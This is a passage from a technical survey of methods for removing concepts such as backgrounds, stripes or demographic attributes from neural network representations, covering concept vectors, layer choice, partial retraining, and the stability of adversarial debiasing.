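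Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend a *pattern* vector, the covariance of the activations with the concept label divided by the label's variance:

Cov(h, A) / Var(A).

For a concept with two groups, this is the difference between their average activations, which is (1, 0) in the example. It needs no tuning and, unlike a classifier's weights, changes in proportion when an activation is rescaled.

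To check such vectors, Dreyer and colleagues added a misleading feature to images and recorded how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the cosine between the pattern vector and the average change was over 0.9, while vectors from four kinds of linear classifier stayed below 0.6. The choice of vector also affected fine-tuning. Pahde and colleagues applied the sensitivity penalty to skin images with a timestamp and measured what share of the evidence for the network's predictions came from the timestamp. In VGG-16, that share fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern vector, but only to 54–60% with the classifier vectors.

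The pattern vector was not always better. For ResNet-18 on the hand X-rays, logistic regression gave 74% accuracy on brightened images and the pattern vector gave 67%. In skin photographs, where the misleading feature was real sticking plasters, all the vectors gave ResNet-18 the same accuracy because the plasters already had little effect on its predictions. Pahde and colleagues prefer classifier weights for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

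A difference of averages includes everything that differs between the groups, not just the concept. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, the difference between women's and men's average activations will partly reflect occupation, and penalizing it will harm the main task. Comparing women and men within each occupation avoids this. Fel and colleagues went further and used 64 birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background, so that only the background differed. In their tests, the difference of averages worked better than classifier weights.

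### Updating the vector as the encoder changes

A vector computed once becomes outdated if the encoder keeps learning. Suppose the background is initially encoded in the first activation, so u = (1, 0), and training reduces the classifier's weight on that activation to zero. If the encoder then starts encoding the background in the second activation, the classifier can use it there while the penalty along (1, 0) stays at zero.

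Fel and colleagues observed this in DINOv2, a pretrained image network. They trained it on 2,066 pictures in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the network could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached 51.6%. A penalty along a fixed vector improved accuracy, but the direction that encoded the background drifted away from that vector. Recomputing the vector every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

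In outline, training with a refreshed vector looks like this:

```
if step % 50 == 0:                       # refresh the concept vector
    u = mean(encoder(x_water)) - mean(encoder(x_land))
    u = constant(u / norm(u))

h = encoder(x)
s = readout(h)
g = gradient(s, h)                       # keep this differentiable
loss = task_loss(s, y) + lam * mean(dot(g, u) ** 2)
step(encoder + readout, loss)
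```

Here `x_water` and `x_land` are the same birds on different backgrounds. The penalty contains a gradient, so the training step differentiates a second time, and the software has to keep the first gradient differentiable.

How often to refresh depends on how quickly the concept reappears. In a linear model, Fel and colleagues show that the new encoding grows at a rate proportional to the correlation between the concept and the network's remaining errors. Gradient descent rebuilds the encoding if the background would still help reduce those errors. Each refresh blocks the newest encoding, which raises the task loss and starts the regrowth again. The regrowth slows as the network learns to use the bird instead. A higher learning rate calls for more frequent refreshes.

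The other methods handle this problem in different ways. Dreyer and colleagues freeze the encoder up to the chosen layer, so the vector stays valid but the representation can't change. David and colleagues update their concept vectors at every step. Kaneko and Bollegala hold the attribute words close to their original activations, so the gender vectors can barely move, but the occupation words can still come to encode gender along a new direction.

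Once refreshing prevents the concept from moving, the exact form of the penalty affects whether it stays in the representation. Fel and colleagues compared the plain gradient penalty with one that also multiplies by the concept coordinate:

(∇s(h)·u)² and (∇s(h)·u)²(u·h)².

The plain penalty falls when the score stops responding to the concept. The product also falls when u·h shrinks, and the encoder can shrink it by no longer representing the background. When the researchers applied the penalties to DINOv2's last layer, the plain penalty left the background easy to detect along its original direction. With the product, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged for each kind of bird.

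## Choosing the layers and the examples that define the concept

The choice of layer matters more because, in practice, the losses remove the concept only partly, and later layers can then rebuild it. If a layer were fully independent of the concept, every later layer would be too, because each layer computes its output from the one before it. The exception is a network with a shortcut connection that carries information around the layer.

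*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether later layers of the language model BERT can recover a concept removed from an earlier one. The researchers used a linear projection to remove words' parts of speech from one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and trained a probe on each of them to predict part of speech. The probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal from deeper layers.

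The pattern reversed when the researchers hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context. After they removed part of speech from the second layer, probes on later layers were 32.7% to 42.1% accurate, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common part of speech. Later layers can probably recover the part of speech if they still encode which word it is.

The layer where a probe can predict a concept most easily may also differ from the layer where the concept most affects the model's predictions. When the words were visible, probes predicted part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it damaged word prediction most at layer 11.

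Further training can also move the concept to other layers. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes what happened when DistilBERT, a small language model, was trained further after its neurons for place names were removed. The concept returned to the later layers, where it had been strongest, and also became stronger in the middle ones. Hidden layers can also keep information that no longer appears in the network's output. *Erase at the Core* (2026), a method for making image networks forget, therefore applies its loss at several layers and gives the deeper ones more weight.

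The right layers also depend on the concept. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and traced its gender bias in recognizing 42 professions to four components in the last layers. Switching them off reduced the bias overall and improved accuracy, though some bias moved from doctors to nurses. The same procedure had weaker and less consistent effects for age, which CLIP seems to encode more diffusely.

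Width matters because a narrow layer has to mix features that a wide one can keep separate. Suppose a wide layer stores a digit's shape s and its striped background c as two activations, (s, c), and the next layer stores only their sum, s + c. The encoder can shrink the second activation at the wide layer and keep the shape, but shrinking the only activation at the narrow layer loses both. Training could instead change the weights that add c to s, but that is harder when thousands of activations are mixed. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, likewise found that removing one feature's direction can damage another feature in a small network that compresses its inputs.

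### A penalty on the concept classifier's weights

Klochkov and colleagues designed their method to work on several layers at once. It uses a separate *concept dataset* of examples with and without the concept, so the main training data needs no concept labels. The concept dataset can be public or synthetic and does not need labels for the main task.

At each chosen layer k, the method fits a linear classifier to the concept dataset. Its weight vector v* minimizes

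(1/N) Σ ℓ(σ(v·hₖ(xᵢ)), aᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖v‖²,

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, σ turns a score into a probability, aᵢ is 1 for concept examples and 0 for the rest, and ρ controls how strongly the classifier favours small weights. The two kinds of example are equally common, so the classifier has no constant term. The network then minimizes

L_task + λ Σₖ ‖vₖ*‖².

The reasoning is that a weight far from zero marks an activation that helps identify the concept. Klochkov and colleagues describe this choice as heuristic. Like other linear adversaries, the classifier cannot detect the concept once the two sets have the same average activations, so the penalty can reach zero while a nonlinear probe still detects it.

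The term with ρ is essential because a classifier may separate its training examples perfectly. Without the term, larger weights would then always lower the loss, and ‖v*‖ would have no finite value to penalize. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted classifiers for 148 concepts in a late layer of an image network, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. The layer has so many activations that every classifier separated its training images perfectly.

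Even with ρ, the network could cheat by rescaling. Take a single activation that equals +a for every concept example and −a for every other example, with ρ = 0.1:

| a | Penalty ‖v*‖² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.28 |

The concept is equally easy to read in all three rows, but multiplying the activation by ten cuts the penalty by about 90%, because a larger activation needs a smaller weight. To prevent this, Klochkov and colleagues apply batch normalization to the layer's output. It subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation, which turns all three rows into a = 1. Standard implementations then multiply the result by a learned scale, which needs to be switched off at the penalized layers because the network can otherwise use it to rescale the activation.

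### Computing the gradient

The penalty, ‖v*‖², depends on the encoder only through v*, which is found by a separate minimization, so the encoder's gradient must account for how v* changes with the encoder. In ordinary adversarial training, the penalty is the classifier's own loss. At the minimum, a small change in v leaves that loss unchanged, so the encoder's gradient can treat v as a constant.

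*Implicit differentiation* finds this movement without differentiating through the fitting process. Let F(v, θ) be the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to v, where θ stands for the encoder's weights. At the minimum F(v*, θ) = 0, and this must stay true when θ changes, so

(∂F/∂v)(dv*/dθ) + ∂F/∂θ = 0.

Writing D for ∂F/∂v gives

dv*/dθ = −D⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ, with D = ρI + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)hᵢhᵢᵀ,

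where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for example i. Some layers of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, output 800,000 numbers. For these, D would have 640 billion entries, too many to store on most hardware. Each training step therefore works with batches:

1. Update v with several gradient steps, each on a new batch from the concept dataset, and keep the activations.
2. Solve Dx = v using those activations. With M examples, a matrix identity called the Woodbury formula reduces this to a problem with an M × M matrix. Ten batches of 64 would need only a 640 × 640 matrix.
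3. Compute −2x·mean[(p − a)h] on the last batch, treating x and v as constants. The gradient of this expression equals the gradient of ‖v*‖². Add it to the task loss, weighted by λ, and update the network.

The method repeats the first two steps for every chosen layer, which makes training slow. Small batches give poor estimates of D and can destabilize training. More classifier steps help but take time, while a larger ρ may leave the classifier too weak to detect the concept. Klochkov and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales badly to larger models.

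### Which layers worked on striped digits

One experiment tested the choice of layers on images of digits. The training digits had stripes whose angle indicated the digit, and the test digits were plain. The concept dataset contained digits with and without stripes. The networks also had to reconstruct the input image from the representation, which made early training more stable.

With the penalty on only the next-to-last layer, a network with ten convolutional layers reached 98% on plain digits and one with five layers reached about 97%. The accuracy of a third network, with four layers, peaked at 96% early on and then fell to 84%. This network narrows sharply at the end, from about 14,000 activations to 3,000. In the other two, the last layer is more than half as wide as the layer before it.

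Adding the penalty to the second layer, the widest, raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%. Penalizing only the third layer, just before the sharp narrowing, could also work well, which suggests that position matters more than the number of layers penalized. Klochkov and colleagues speculate that narrowing entangles the stripes with useful features, so the stripes have to be removed before it. But the three networks also differ in depth and filter size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of narrowing.

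Their rule is to penalize most of the layers that precede a contraction, which are those whose output is much larger than the next layer's. They then tried many combinations of layers in a 14-layer residual network, whose blocks repeatedly narrow and widen. By their count, layers 4, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 13 precede a contraction. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Penalized layers | How many precede a contraction | Plain test digits (%) | Striped training digits (%) |
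|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8, 11, 13 | 4 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 | 6 | 93.5 | 90.9 |
| 4, 7, 10, 13 | 4 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| 4, 7, 8, 10, 13 | 5 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| 4, 7, 10, 11, 13 | 5 | 86.1 | 90.5 |
| 2, 8, 10, 11 | 3 | 79.8 | 98.9 |
| 5, 6, 7, 13 | 2 | 74.5 | 97.4 |
| 5, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 3 | 57.7 | 100.0 |
| 5, 7, 10 | 2 | 50.9 | 100.0 |
| 3, 7, 8 | 2 | 49.8 | 100.0 |
| 1, 2, 9, 12 | 0 | 47.0 | 100.0 |
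| 5, 6, 9, 12 | 0 | 35.5 | 100.0 |
| 1, 6, 11 | 1 | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| 2, 4, 12 | 1 | 32.6 | 100.0 |
| 3, 5, 9 | 0 | 19.7 | 100.0 |

The published table labels the two accuracy columns the other way round. That must be a mistake, because a network that still relies on the stripes would score 100% on the striped training digits and poorly on plain ones.

Every combination with at least four of the six layers that precede a contraction reached 86% or more, and no other combination reached 80%. The number of penalized layers does not explain this, because layers 5, 6, 9 and 12 together gave only 35.5%. However, all five successful combinations include layer 13, the last hidden layer, and only one of the other ten does. The results therefore fit almost as well with the explanation that layer 13 is necessary and a few earlier layers help. The threshold of four is also not firm, because the paper's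 appendix leaves layer 11 off the list of layers that precede a contraction, and by that count the best combination contains only three.

### Gains on faces, losses on birds

Klochkov and colleagues next measured worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, which correlates with being female. In Waterbirds, the task was to distinguish water birds from land birds, both of which mostly appear on matching backgrounds. The other two datasets were coloured digits, 90% of which had a colour that agreed with the label, and striped digits, 95% of which had stripes that matched the digit.

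The table includes two other methods for comparison. *Just Train Twice* trains a network, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. *Group DRO* directly optimizes accuracy on the worst group but requires a group label for every training example. Every method was tuned using group labels in the validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
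|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 0.2 | 93.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 91.1 |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 96.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 96.0 |

The method did four points better than ordinary training on CelebA but 17 points worse on Waterbirds. It helped a great deal on the coloured digits, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points.

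Klochkov and colleagues suggest that the method removes high-level features well, while low-level ones such as colour and background are too deeply ingrained. This would explain a failure to improve on Waterbirds, but not why accuracy dropped so far below that of ordinary training. Entanglement explains the drop better, since removing the background may also have removed features of the birds. The layers may also have been poorly chosen, since the researchers penalized convolutional layers 22, 40 and 49 of ResNet-50 for both faces and birds, although the two concepts need not be encoded in the same layers. Fel and colleagues' sensitivity penalty worked well on a similar bird task, so backgrounds can be dealt with.

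In another test, the researchers deleted every blond man from the CelebA training set. In an 18-layer network, accuracy on blond men was then 81.1% with the method and 73.3% with ordinary training. In a 50-layer network, it was 80.3% with the method and 76.8% with ordinary training. Results varied by 4 to 9 points between runs, so the difference in the 50-layer network is weak evidence. The researchers attribute the smaller network's better results to its fewer contracting layers.

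### Retraining only some of the layers

If the network already works, a related choice is which layers to retrain. In *Two-step adversarial debiasing with partial learning*, Correa, Jeong and colleagues (2021) removed information about patients' race from two medical networks. One identified three conditions, or their absence, in 137,985 chest X-rays. The other graded breast density from 1 (fatty) to 4 (extremely dense) in 34,134 mammograms.

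To choose the layers, the researchers disabled 10% of the filters in one convolutional layer at a time and recorded how much worse the network became at predicting the diagnosis and the patient's race. They then used *partial retraining*, which meant retraining the layer where disabling filters worsened race prediction the most, along with every layer after it. For comparison, they also retrained the whole network.

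Each training step had two passes. The first trained the network to predict both the main-task label and race, and the second reversed the gradient for race. Both passes gave race the same weight, 0.53, so the two race gradients largely cancelled out in the encoder, except for differences caused by changes between the passes. The pressure to remove race may therefore have been weak.

The table gives AUROC, then the ratio of a group's true-positive rate to that of white patients. The researchers consider ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 fair. Each cell lists values for the original network / partial retraining / full retraining. The values come from the fuller results on a poster by Correa and colleagues.

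| | AUROC | Black patients' ratio | Asian patients' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray: collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 1.10 / 1.12 / 1.06 | – |
| X-ray: edema | 0.90 / 0.88 / 0.88 | 1.33 / 1.11 / 1.15 | – |
| X-ray: air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.91 / 0.89 | – |
| X-ray: no finding | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.73 / 0.80 | – |
| Breast density 1 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 1.38 / 1.31 / 1.11 | 3.38 / 1.90 / 1.67 |
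| Breast density 2 | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.79 / 0.81 |
| Breast density 3 | 0.92 / 0.90 / 0.92 | 1.05 / 1.66 / 0.84 | 1.98 / 2.84 / 2.15 |
| Breast density 4 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | – | – |

On the X-rays, partial retraining brought the ratios for edema and pneumothorax into the fair range but pushed the ratio for healthy scans out of it. On the mammograms, it preserved AUROC slightly better on average than full retraining. But full retraining left all six ratios closer to 1, and partial retraining made both ratios for density 3 considerably worse. The preprint favours partial retraining partly because the preprint reports the two figures for Asian women with density 1 the wrong way round, as 1.67 for partial and 1.89 for full.

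AUROC also doesn't reflect all of the damage. The share of fatty breasts that the network correctly identified fell from 86% to 68% under both kinds of retraining. Race is related to breast density, so marginal removal may discard information the task needs.

Later work replaced the filter test with concept activation vectors. Correa-Medero, Patel and Banerjee (2023), in *Adversarial Debiasing techniques towards 'fair' skin lesion classification*, used them to find the layer where skin colour was easiest to detect. They report that the retrained network identified malignant lesions equally well on lighter and darker skin.

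*Efficient adversarial debiasing with concept activation vector* (2024) applies the same idea to X-rays and mammograms, but retrains the layers up to the one responsible for race instead of those after it. On X-rays from other sources, the average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the original network and 0.81 for ordinary fine-tuning. On mammograms from mostly Hispanic patients, AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.86. These are large gains in accuracy on new populations, but AUROC alone does not show whether the network lost information about race.

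### What the examples teach the concept classifier

A concept vector represents whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the intended concept. To demonstrate this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect horses, collected horse-free images that it mistook for horses, and trained a second classifier to detect those images. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of classifier detected the concept with 74% accuracy without having seen it in training, compared with 81% for the first kind. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Much of a concept vector may therefore represent the concept's usual surroundings, and a penalty along that vector would remove those too.

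Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network on synthetic images in which only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and the network's output for striped triangles appeared to depend on redness. But the network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not use colour. A penalty on "red" would have suppressed information about shape that the network needed.

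The examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for medical features of skin lesions, such as irregular streaks. The classifiers reached only 50% to 65% accuracy when the negative examples were random images, but 60% to 75% when they were lesions that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. A vector can also encode where the concept appears in the image. When all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, the vector represented stripes on the left.

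Different datasets can also produce different vectors for the same concept. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) fitted vectors for 32 concepts on each of two photograph collections. The two vectors for a concept were generally not very similar, although both detected it well.

Klochkov and colleagues tested concept examples from a mismatched source by replacing the digits in their concept dataset with letters, some plain and some striped at random angles. Accuracy on plain digits fell by only about 3%, even though the network was never trained on plain digits. Stripes look the same behind a letter as behind a digit, so this is a favourable case.

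They chose examples more carefully for the CelebA face task, taking men and women only from people with brown hair so that the gender vector would not include hair colour. This resembles class-conditional removal because it compares men and women within one main-task label, "not blond". They used the same examples to train a network to distinguish photographs of British professors from those of primary school teachers. A linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell to chance at the last layer, while its accuracy on age and glasses fell only slightly.

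If the goal is demographic parity in a particular population, the concept dataset should instead match that population, including its correlations. Klochkov and colleagues did this with 10,000 CelebA images and found that penalizing the last hidden layer was enough. When their network predicted whether people had labelled a face attractive, its equalized-odds gap was 7.3 points, compared with 14.8 for an earlier method, but its accuracy was lower (70.9% against 74.6%).

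### A procedure for choosing

1. **Start from the use.** If someone else will receive a layer's activations, that layer must be on the list. If only the decisions matter, begin with the last hidden layer.
2. **Collect matched examples.** The best are pairs that differ only in the concept, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. Otherwise, take examples with and without the concept from the same source, in equal numbers and with the same mix of main-task labels. Vary the concept's position and appearance.
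3. **Check what the classifier has learned.** Test it on examples that share the concept's usual surroundings but lack the concept. If it labels many of them positive, add them to the negative examples and refit. A second, independently collected set gives a further check.
4. **Map the network.** Fit a new classifier at each candidate layer, because a vector from one layer has no fixed meaning in another. Record how well it detects the concept and how strongly the output responds to its vector.
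5. **Add a wide layer.** Write down each layer's output size and find the widest layer before a sharp narrowing. Penalize it together with the layer from step 1, and add more layers if the concept reappears between them. In a residual network, apply the penalty after the shortcut connection rejoins the main path.
6. **Compare a few combinations.** Run each with several random seeds, alongside ordinary training and a penalty on the last hidden layer alone. Judge them on held-out data where the concept no longer predicts the label, and include the worst group's accuracy. On Waterbirds, this comparison would have favoured ordinary training.
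7. **Freeze layers last.** Partial retraining saves computation, but any frozen layer keeps whatever it encoded about the concept. Compare it with full retraining on every group and every class before relying on it.

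## Keeping the training stable

Adversarial runs tend to follow the same course. Early on, the encoder learns features that help with the main task, and the adversary learns to predict the concept from them. The encoder then changes those features until the adversary's accuracy falls to about chance and fluctuates there for the rest of the run. Elazar and Goldberg saw this with every pair of task and concept they tested. When they removed race from a sentiment classifier, main-task accuracy also peaked early and then dropped.

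An adversary can perform at chance, as it would if the concept had been removed, even when the encoder and adversary are only reacting to each other's updates and the concept never goes away. A model with just two numbers shows how this can happen.

### Two numbers going in circles

Suppose the representation is a single activation, equal to x for everyone in one group and −x for everyone in the other. The adversary multiplies it by a weight y to get its score for the first group. Its loss is then the same for every example:

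ln(1 + e^(−xy)) ≈ ln 2 − xy/2 for small x and y.

Up to a constant factor, the adversary maximizes xy to lower this loss, and the encoder minimizes xy to raise it. The solution is x = 0, y = 0, where the concept is absent from the activation and the adversary's output favors no label.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse this game to explain why image generators are hard to train against a classifier that tries to spot their output. With step size η, there are two common ways to update:

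- *Simultaneous updates* compute x − ηy and y + ηx from the old values of both numbers.
- *Alternating updates* change x first and then use the new x to update y.

Gradient reversal with a single optimizer step is simultaneous. After one such step, the squared distance from the solution is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

so every step moves the players further away. With η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is 1.01⁵⁰ = 1.64 times what it was, an increase of 64%.

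At the start, x = 1 and y = 0, so the activation fully encodes the concept and the adversary has learned nothing. After 16 steps, x has just passed zero, so the concept is almost gone. But y is now 1.08, close to its peak, and it keeps pushing x down. After 32 steps, x is −1.17, and the activation encodes the concept more strongly than at the start, with the groups swapped.

The adversary classifies everyone correctly when x and y have the same sign and incorrectly when their signs differ. Its accuracy therefore averages about 50% over a full cycle, even though a new classifier could identify the groups perfectly at almost any moment.

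Alternating updates avoid the outward spiral. They keep x² + y² − ηxy constant, so from the same starting point the players circle the solution at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that in all games of this product form, simultaneous updates diverge at any step size, while alternating updates stay bounded for step sizes up to a limit, which is 2 in this game. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) points out that theorists have mostly studied simultaneous updates because they are simpler to analyse, although practitioners more naturally alternate.

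### What damping changes

Circling stops if something pulls the adversary's weight back towards zero. Suppose the adversary maximizes xy − (γ/2)y² instead of xy, which amounts to adding weight decay. The simultaneous update for y becomes y + η(x − γy), and over many steps the squared distance changes by an average factor of

1 − ηγ + η²

per step. It shrinks only if γ is larger than η, so weak damping requires a small step.

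| Update rule (step 0.1, starting at x = 1, y = 0) | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Simultaneous, damping γ = 0.05 | 1.30 |
| Alternating | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extrapolation | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, damping γ = 0.5 | 0.14 |

One remedy that Gidel and colleagues propose is extrapolation, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original position. They also show that averaging the positions over a run with alternating updates gives a point that approaches the solution, even though the positions themselves never do. With simultaneous updates, the average does not approach the solution either.

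Real activations vary within each group, which adds some damping. If they have standard deviation σ around x and −x, the adversary's loss gains a term of about σ²y²/8, because a large weight makes the adversary confidently wrong on some examples. Relative to the xy term, this is damping of γ = σ²/2, or 0.5 when σ is 1.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) gives a matching result for image generators. Training can circle forever when the data fill only a thin slice of the space. It converges if it starts near the solution and either noise is added to the classifier's inputs or the size of the classifier's gradient with respect to those inputs is penalized. For a linear adversary, that gradient is the weight y, so the penalty is the same as weight decay. A hidden layer can also have directions in which the activations hardly vary, and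 the natural damping is weak in those directions.

### How much carries over to deep networks

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, treat the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary as three players. Their game is not a simple product like xy, since the task loss adds curvature and two of the players partly cooperate. But the conflict between step size and damping remains. Near a solution, the weights rotate at some speed b while decaying towards it at some rate a. When rotation is much faster than decay, gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below about 2a/b². In the researchers' numerical example, a is 3 and b is about 99, which limits the learning rate to 0.0006. (The paper prints 0.0062, but its own formula gives a tenth of that.)

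This analysis assumes that training starts close to a solution and uses all the data at every step. The experimental results still partly match it. On handwritten digits, plain gradient descent was the most stable standard optimizer, followed by gradient descent with momentum. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, was the least stable and diverged at learning rates above 0.001.

Acuna and colleagues recommend a solver that averages the gradient at the current weights with the gradient after a trial step. For a network trained on rendered 3D models and tested on real photographs, the solver raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%. With a stronger adaptation method, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% and needed about a third as many steps, though each step took up to twice as long.

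The two-number game explains the cycling well, but it is a poor guide to which optimizer will work best. In the game, extrapolation converges, while the averaging solver only follows the circle. On the digits, extrapolation failed at learning rates above 0.006 and did worse than plain gradient descent.

It also leaves out the drawback of damping, which is that a restrained adversary finds less of the concept. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022) tested a related form of restraint in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*. Their method moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises a loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss.

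A network trained on labelled artwork and tested on clip art reached 54.3% accuracy with ordinary adversarial training. Flattening only the task loss raised this to 55.7% and prevented the late drops in accuracy seen in ordinary runs. Flattening only the adversary's loss lowered accuracy to 51.0%, because the adversary became worse at telling artwork from clip art. It therefore seems safer to stabilize the task training first and restrain the adversary only as much as necessary. However, both studies judge success by accuracy in the new domain, which does not show how much of the removed concept a new probe could still recover.

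*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which describes a method for removing undesired knowledge from language models, gives another reason to alternate. Training the classifier for a while, then the main network, then the classifier again worked better than gradient reversal. The paper suggests this is because one network needs a large gradient when the other needs a small one. When the classifier is confident, it has little left to learn and the main network has the most to change, but gradient reversal gives both a small gradient.

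### The gap between the adversary and a new classifier

Elazar and Goldberg's study made researchers wary of the adversary's score. Their main experiment used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development. They took the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the text. The race labels were proxies based on dialect, which was estimated from the author's location and words. Each combination of sentiment and race was equally common, so guessing would be right half the time. A small recurrent network processed the words in order, and an adversary with one hidden layer of 300 units was trained to predict race from the network's final state.

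After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy on the development tweets. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy was 59.7%. Without an adversary, accuracy on the development tweets had been 64.5%.

Other concepts were harder to remove. When the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, adversarial training lowered a new classifier's accuracy on race from 71.5% to 63.1%, on gender from 60.1% to 58.5%, and on age from 59.4% to 57.3%.

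A new classifier trained on 90% of the training tweets identified race in the remaining 10% with 62.2% accuracy, so the encoder had not fully hidden race even in the tweets it trained on. This counts against overfitting as the explanation for the leak. The two-number game suggests that the adversary lagged behind an encoder that kept changing. Rare words may also have contributed, since Elazar and Goldberg found that tweets whose race label leaked in run after run contained rarer words, which would have received fewer updates in training.

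They then tried to strengthen the adversary. Each cell below gives main-task accuracy, then leakage in percentage points.

| Adversary | Sentiment / race | Mention / gender | Mention / age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 / 14.5 | 77.5 / 10.1 | 74.7 / 9.4 |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 64.7 / 6.0 | 75.6 / 8.5 | 72.5 / 7.3 |
| 500 units | 64.1 / 6.7 | 73.8 / 8.1 | 71.4 / 4.3 |
| 8,000 units | 65.0 / 7.1 | 75.7 / 5.4 | 71.9 / 9.8 |
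| λ = 1.5 | 64.9 / 7.4 | 75.6 / 4.9 | 72.5 / 6.8 |
| λ = 5 | 50.0 / – | 73.6 / 6.5 | 69.0 / 3.2 |
| Two adversaries | 62.4 / 7.4 | 74.8 / 6.4 | 72.8 / 8.8 |
| Five adversaries | 63.8 / 4.8 | 74.3 / 4.1 | 70.1 / 5.7 |

No setting removed the concept completely, and none was best for all three pairs. A larger λ helped with gender and age but not with race. Above λ = 5, training became so unstable that performance on the main task never exceeded 50%, and for sentiment this already happened at λ = 5.

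Using several adversaries with different random starting weights helped most consistently, but it has a similar limit. With five adversaries, main-task accuracy stayed at chance for five passes through the data before it began to rise. With ten, the network could not learn the main task at all. Combining the changes did not help further.

The results also vary erratically with the number of adversaries, which suggests that chance plays a part. When the researchers skewed the training data so that race predicted sentiment, leakage was 10.6 points with one adversary, 20.8 with two, 17.9 with three and 8.6 with five.

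Later work has mostly supported their warning. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tried adversarial training on similar data and abandoned it as "highly unstable and impractical". One of their alternatives also trains a classifier to predict race, but doesn't pass its gradient to the encoder. It multiplies each example's task loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the classifier's probability for the correct group, so tweets that clearly reveal race count for less. In BERT, this cut the true-positive-rate gap from 0.27 to 0.12, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. However, training collapses if γ is too large. In the X-ray models described earlier, probes still recovered sex almost perfectly after adversarial training, so the problem also affects image models and larger networks.

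### Setting the controls

Recent studies differ in their tasks and in the concepts they hide. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, hide skin type or age from classical and simulated quantum classifiers. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, hide group membership from networks that outline objects in images. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* (2025) predicts cancer deaths while hiding where the tumour came from, and *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) hides which dataset a recording belongs to.

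| | Adversarial weight λ | Optimizer and learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | 0 for 5 epochs, then a linear rise to 0.15 at epoch 25 | Adam, 0.001 |
| Parikh and colleagues (segmentation) | Rises from 0 | AdamW, 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.0005 for the adversary |
| *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal* | Fixed | AdamW, 0.0001 for both |
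| *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* | 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the share of training completed | – |

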